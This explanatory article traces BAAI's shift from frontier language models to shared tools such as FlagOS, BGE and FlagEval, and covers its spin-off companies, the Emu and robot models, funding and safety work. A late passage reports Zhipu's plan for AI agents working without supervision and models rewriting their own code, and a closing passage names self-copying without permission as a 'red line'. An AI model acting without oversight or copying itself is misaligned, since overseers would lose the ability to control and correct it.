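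BAAI's first dean came from Peking University, whose scientists also worked on Wu Dao, but Huxiu finds that the university hasn't produced a company like Zhipu. Its best-known AI startup, Galbot, makes robots. Huxiu attributes the difference to the research of the university's leading professors, which is more often in robotics, vision and brain-like computing, and to its habit of helping startups through incubators and funds. Some of its graduates do hold senior positions at DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One comparison can't settle the question, but it suggests that having a laboratory ready to become a company mattered more than taking part in Wu Dao.

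Supporters of BAAI can reply that the Tsinghua groups were separate until Wu Dao brought them together. Tang and Liu Zhiyuan ran different laboratories. The project also drew in scientists from technology companies, according to *Large Language Models for Chinese*, a short overview of the first Wu Dao models. Besides the Wu Dao name, the groups shared results such as the Wu Dao text collection and the FastMoE software. A single laboratory would have struggled to do all this in 2020, when few people in China had trained a large language model.

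This reply is convincing about the research but less so about the companies. Wu Dao gave the founders data, tools and practice that might have taken them longer to get on their own. But Yang already knew Tang, who had taught him, Liu already had a laboratory with students, and Zhipu existed before the project started. BAAI probably made these companies better prepared, but it is hard to argue that they would not exist without it.

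Xingyuanzhi doesn't fit the Tsinghua explanation, since its founder came from JD.com and its technical leaders from BAAI and Peking University. It also fits BAAI's usual description of its role less well than the other companies do. In the May 2025 interview, Huang Tiejun called incubating AI companies a by-product and said that BAAI's real task was original, "0-to-1" innovation, according to Peking University. He wanted BAAI to be the "first stop" for AI talent in Beijing, which implies that people will move on, as Liu Zhiyuan and Yang did when they went from Wu Dao to their companies. Less than three months after the interview, BAAI deliberately started a company itself by launching Xingyuanzhi. It has since lent the company a research director and opened a laboratory with it.

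## Did BAAI turn from frontier developer into platform provider?

BAAI has become partly a platform provider, supplying software, data and tests that others use to build models, but it still trains its own models for images, video, robots and brain signals. It has stopped developing general language models. Wang Zhongyuan, its dean since 2024, said in June 2026 that the institute no longer did any pure language-model research and had finished that work two years earlier, according to Jiemian News' *专访智源王仲远* (2026).

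### Releases from 2021 to 2026

If BAAI had simply turned into a platform provider, its general language models would have become smaller or rarer after 2021, it would have built more shared tools, and its leaders would have started describing its purpose differently.

| Year | General language models | Shared tools | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Wu Dao 1.0 and 2.0 | FastMoE, public Wu Dao text | CogView (images) |
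| 2022 | No major release | FlagAI, Jiuding | MetaWorm (a simulated worm) |
| 2023 | Aquila (7 billion parameters), Aquila2 (up to 70 billion) | FlagEval, BGE | Emu (text, images and video) |
| 2024 | Tele-FLM (52 billion, then 1 trillion), with China Telecom | BGE-M3, FlagOS | Emu3 |
| 2025 | No major release | New versions of FlagOS | RoboBrain 2.0 (robots), Emu3.5 |
| 2026 | No major release | FlagOS 2.1 | Physis-v0.1, RoboBrain Orca, Brainμ 1.0 (brain signals) |

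BAAI kept building large language models for three years after Wu Dao 2.0, and then more or less stopped. The models did not shrink steadily during that time. Aquila had 1/250 as many parameters as Wu Dao 2.0, but because it was dense, it probably used more of them on each word (7 billion, compared with about 4.8 billion). In 2024, BAAI and China Telecom expanded a dense model from 52 billion parameters to 1 trillion.

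BAAI also changed how it described its purpose. In 2021 its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, described Wu Dao as an attempt to build the biggest and most powerful model possible. In November 2026 Wang told 贝壳财经 that BAAI cared more about being a "platform" and "soil" in which young researchers could grow.

### Lin Yonghua's iceberg

Lin Yonghua, BAAI's chief engineer, gave an early version of the platform argument in a lecture in Shanghai on 20 June 2023, which the newspaper Wenhui Daily printed as *打造基座大模型等同于AI中的CPU* (2023). She compared products such as ChatGPT to the tip of an iceberg and said BAAI's mission was to build the part below the water: base models, data sets, data-cleaning tools, tests, and software for running models on different chips. She said BAAI would release all of it for companies to use commercially.

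Lin's main argument was that it was wasteful for many companies to each train a base model when a non-profit institute could train a good one and give it away. A base model learns general knowledge before anyone adapts it to a task, and Lin considered it as important to AI as a processor is to a computer. She put the total cost of a model with 30 billion parameters at 20 million yuan, including 100,000 yuan of computing for each day of training, and that of a model with more than 100 billion parameters at over 40 million yuan.

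Few such models existed in China at the time. Lin counted 11 open Chinese language models released between January and May 2023. Only two were base models, and only one, a chat model, allowed commercial use, compared with 16 of 39 foreign models.

BAAI responded with Aquila, whose chat version was small enough to run on cheap hardware. Lin said it ran in 4 gigabytes of memory. Its 7 billion parameters take up 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. The team also trained a coding version twice, once on Nvidia chips and once on Chinese ones.

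The Chinese training text came from a collection that BAAI had been building since 2019, and more than 99 percent of it came from websites in China. Lin presented this as a safety measure, because those sites are registered with the authorities. Relying on them also left out much of the Chinese writing that the country's censors don't control.

Lin therefore still expected BAAI to train base models. That part of her plan lapsed, while the tools around the models grew. Companies have since filled the gap she described. Zhipu, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

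### What the tools do

FlagAI, from 2022, is a collection of code for training, adapting and running large models, and includes several trained models. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, accepted it as an early-stage project that year.

FlagOS makes it easier to run AI models on chips from different makers, which has become more important as US export controls have tightened. A model runs as a long series of operators, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Nvidia supplies fast operators for its own chips, and every other chipmaker has to write its own. Adapting 10 models to 32 kinds of chip separately would take 320 pieces of work. FlagOS puts a shared layer between the models and the chips, so that each model and each kind of chip needs adapting only once, for a total of 42. Engineers still have to tune the results for speed,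 so the actual reduction in work is smaller.

The layer has three main parts: a library of operators, a compiler that translates them for each chip, and communication software that lets many chips train one model together. By June 2026 the library held more than 600 operators, according to 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026). FlagOS 2.1 supported 32 chips from 18 makers, although the communication software worked with only 12 of them. BAAI counted 375,000 downloads.

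BGE (BAAI General Embedding) is a family of small models that help computers search by meaning. A BGE model turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers. During training it learns to give similar vectors to texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and different vectors to texts that don't. To search a library, a program compares the vector q of the question with the vector d of each document:

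similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Dividing by the bottom corrects for the lengths of the vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.6, 0.8), a document at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and one at (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the program returns the first document. Chatbots often use this kind of search to find documents before they answer. A company can use BGE with any language model, including one that competes with BAAI's own.

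BAAI says it has released more than 200 open models, with over a billion downloads in total. BGE probably accounts for many of these downloads, since its models are small and programs often download small models automatically. The number of people who use the models must therefore be far lower.

BAAI was not short of computing power by the standards of 2022. Its computing platform, Jiuding, had a capacity of 1,000 petaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations a second, in September of that year. The 768 chips that Zhipu paid for to train GLM-130B could do about 240 petaflops at most. If the two figures count the same kind of operation, Jiuding was about four times as powerful and, at the efficiency the GLM-130B team measured, could have trained that model in about 11 days. But other users shared the platform, and its mix of chip designs would have made one large training run harder.

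FlagEval is BAAI's system for testing models. In June 2023 it had 22 sets of questions in Chinese and English, with more than 80,000 items. Lin described three stages:

1. A computer marks the answers that have a clear right or wrong.
2. People judge open-ended writing, sometimes with help from ChatGPT.
3. People who did not work on the model play the part of users and ask it malicious or awkward questions.

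She admitted that exam questions had often leaked into training data, which makes models look more knowledgeable than they are. Lin reported that AquilaChat had achieved the best results with about half the training data of other models, but BAAI had a conflict of interest because it had built both the model and the test. FlagEval is easier to trust on language models now that BAAI no longer enters its own.

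### From Emu to Physis

Meanwhile BAAI worked on models that combine text with pictures and video. *Emu* (2023) introduced one that learned to predict the next piece of a sequence, either a word or part of an image. It still needed a separate diffusion model to turn its predictions into a picture by starting with random noise and removing the noise step by step.

*Emu3* (2024) removed that second model. It converts images into tokens, like those used for text. It divides a 512-by-512-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid and replaces each cell with the closest of 32,768 learned visual patterns. The resulting 4,096 tokens can come before or after text. The model then learns to predict the next token, as GPT does, except that the token may represent either text or part of an image.

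Emu3 generates an image from a text description by predicting the 4,096 visual tokens one after another. It extends a video the same way, predicting the tokens that follow the existing frames.

This design let the team reuse methods from language models with little change, such as training on pairs of outputs that people had ranked. Generation is slow, because the model must make thousands of predictions in a row. The team found that Emu3 could compete with diffusion models on VBench, a standard test of video generation. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. According to 雷峰网, it was the first large-model research led by a Chinese research institute to appear in the journal, though the company DeepSeek had published there four months earlier.

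Emu3.5, from October 2025, makes images of up to 2,048 pixels. *Emu3.5* (2025) reports that on one five-part test of image generation, the model scored 0.994 out of 1 for writing legible text inside pictures and 0.902 for following the description. It scored only 0.345 for reasoning and 0.151 for variety, and its average was 0.564. BAAI's team judged it about as good at making and editing pictures as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a leading model at the time. Emu3.5 is therefore the best evidence that BAAI could still work near the frontier after it had left language models.

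BAAI's robot models depend more on other developers' work. *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that combines an image encoder with a language model. BAAI started from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, so it was itself building on a company's platform. The team trained the model first to understand space and time, then to plan for robots, and finally to reason step by step.

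BAAI has used the name Wujie for its new models since June 2025. China Science Daily's *第八届北京智源大会召开* (2026) reports that it launched two more in June 2026. RoboBrain Orca jointly produces verbal reasoning, a prediction of what the robot will see, and the robot's next action. Physis-v0.1 is a world model, like Xingyuanzhi's ω-EVA. To illustrate what such a model must learn, Wang describes a cup of coffee and a capped bottle of water on a table. People know without thinking that knocking over the coffee would be worse, but he says no robot knows this yet.

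BAAI calls Physis the world's first general world foundation model. 雷峰网 describes Physis as both released and still in development, and its launch report gives no test scores. Wang told Jiemian News that the field had not agreed on a definition of a general world foundation model, and that direct comparison was impossible without one. If he is right, nobody can check BAAI's claim to be first.

### Three explanations

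**Companies with more money displaced BAAI.** Nobody at BAAI says this outright, but Wang came close when he told 贝壳财经 that the institute faced "resource constraints" and had to find its place between universities with plenty of talent and companies with plenty of resources. He also said that BAAI had once looked a lot like OpenAI, as a non-profit under a council, but only OpenAI turned commercial.

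The gap opened quickly. At Lin's prices, BAAI's early city funding, which averaged 170 million yuan a year, could have paid for about four models with more than 100 billion parameters if it had bought nothing else. Zhipu's 2024 research budget of 2.2 billion yuan could have paid for more than 50. BAAI's funding has probably grown since 2019, and the companies spent on more than training, but the difference is too large for these two factors to explain.

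**BAAI always meant to do early research and hand it on**, according to Huang Tiejun, who now chairs its council, and Wang. This fits Huang's remark that BAAI should do what companies are reluctant to do. Wang says BAAI gives mature projects to the market, and he names Zhipu, Moonshot AI and ModelBest as the companies that took over its language-model work.

The dates fit this account badly. Wang places the end of BAAI's language research in about 2024. By then Zhipu had been training its own large models for two years, and Moonshot already had a popular chatbot. Both were already competing with BAAI, so they did not need it to hand language research over to them. Zhang's ambition to build the biggest possible model also sounds more like a frontier developer's than that of an institute planning to step aside. But Tang Jie has supported a milder version of the claim. In a letter to Zhipu's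 staff on 11 July 2026, he credited Wu Dao with turning an idea into a consensus among several hundred scientists.

The same letter undermines the idea that companies will not do long-range research. Tang announced a two-year plan called "Touch High", which puts research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of short-term income. 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) prints the letter in full. It has four parts:

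- Long tasks, in which a model would work for weeks or months and split a goal such as designing a cancer drug into thousands of smaller jobs.
- Groups of AI agents that work together without supervision, checking each other's code and sharing out computing power.
- Self-training, in which models produce their own training data and rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment.
- Safety, with spending "at the ten-billion level" (presumably yuan) on interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its decisions.

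There are reasons to be cautious about Tang's plan. DoNews reports that Zhipu's shares had fallen more than 19 percent by the previous day's close, after early investors became free to sell, so Tang had to reassure investors as well as inspire staff. The company was worth HK$731.2 billion at the time, according to 每日经济新闻, more than a quarter below its June peak. Customers already pay Zhipu for long tasks and agents, so the plan is closer to the market than Tang suggests. The interpretability budget alone would be more than four times Zhipu's total research spending in 2024.

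Still, Zhipu raised about US$5 billion two months later. Even if it carries out only part of the plan, AGI research in China is no longer "what companies are reluctant to do". That phrase better describes some of BAAI's other work. Chipmakers have little reason to make their rivals' chips easier to use, as FlagOS does, and few model companies would spend heavily on a shared collection of brain recordings.

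**BAAI still works at the frontier, but in other areas.** Wang also holds this view. He says that Chinese and foreign laboratories are starting from almost the same point in world models, and that nobody has fully used video, a huge source of training data. Emu3.5 supports his view on images. On world models, his argument depends on the field being young, and he compares it to deep learning in about 2012.

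That advantage may not last. If world models improve as language models did, they will need more data and larger training runs, and companies will again have more money for both. Wang told Jiemian News that his team was not particularly large and had enough resources for the research stage. He expects to expand it only when the work moves towards products, which is when BAAI says it gives projects away. General models are another threat. Wang accepts that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a major advance, but doubts that a model running on distant servers could control a factory, where one network fault might stop the whole production line.

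BAAI's annual conference shows how its position has changed. According to 每日经济新闻's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续* (2026), the stars in 2023 were foreign, led by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In 2024 they were the founders of Chinese model companies, and fans mobbed Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. In 2025 the star was a robot maker's founder. BAAI can still attract the field's leaders, but since 2024 its main guests have often been people who build the kinds of systems it has stopped building.

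### Departures, costs and the US blacklist

The departures probably hurt BAAI. Tang, Liu Zhiyuan and Yang had all turned to their companies by early 2023, taking much of the experience from Wu Dao with them. But BAAI went on to train Aquila, Aquila2 and Tele-FLM without them, so the departures alone can't explain why it stopped training such models in 2024.

The US blacklist came too late to explain BAAI's shift. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, citing national security, and BAAI that March, alleging that it developed technology for military purposes. Both rejected the accusations. By Wang's account, BAAI had already left language models before it was listed. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on the list, and the government usually refuses one. Yet Zhipu has released all its GLM-5 models while on the list, which suggests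 that a listing need not end frontier work. Wider US limits on chip sales to China, in force since October 2022, may have mattered more, because they raised the cost of large training runs for everyone in the country.

Rising computing costs best fit the timing of BAAI's shift. They rose fastest in 2023 and 2024, when investors were putting billions into Chinese model companies and BAAI, as a non-profit, could not raise money by selling shares. By 2024 those companies were also releasing good language models for free, so another from BAAI would have added little. A lack of money seems to have kept BAAI from competing in language models, while its research tradition determined what it worked on next.

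### Who is responsible for safety

BAAI hosts discussions of AI safety and develops tests, while companies that release frontier models are directly responsible for them. In March 2024 BAAI hosted a meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" that AI systems should never cross, such as copying themselves without permission. It also planned a December 2026 release of safety tests for AI in robots. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, define intolerable risks, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below the limit. In the July 2026 letter, Tang promises research and says that Zhipu builds ethics and law into its models, but sets no such limits and does not say when Zhipu would hold a model back.
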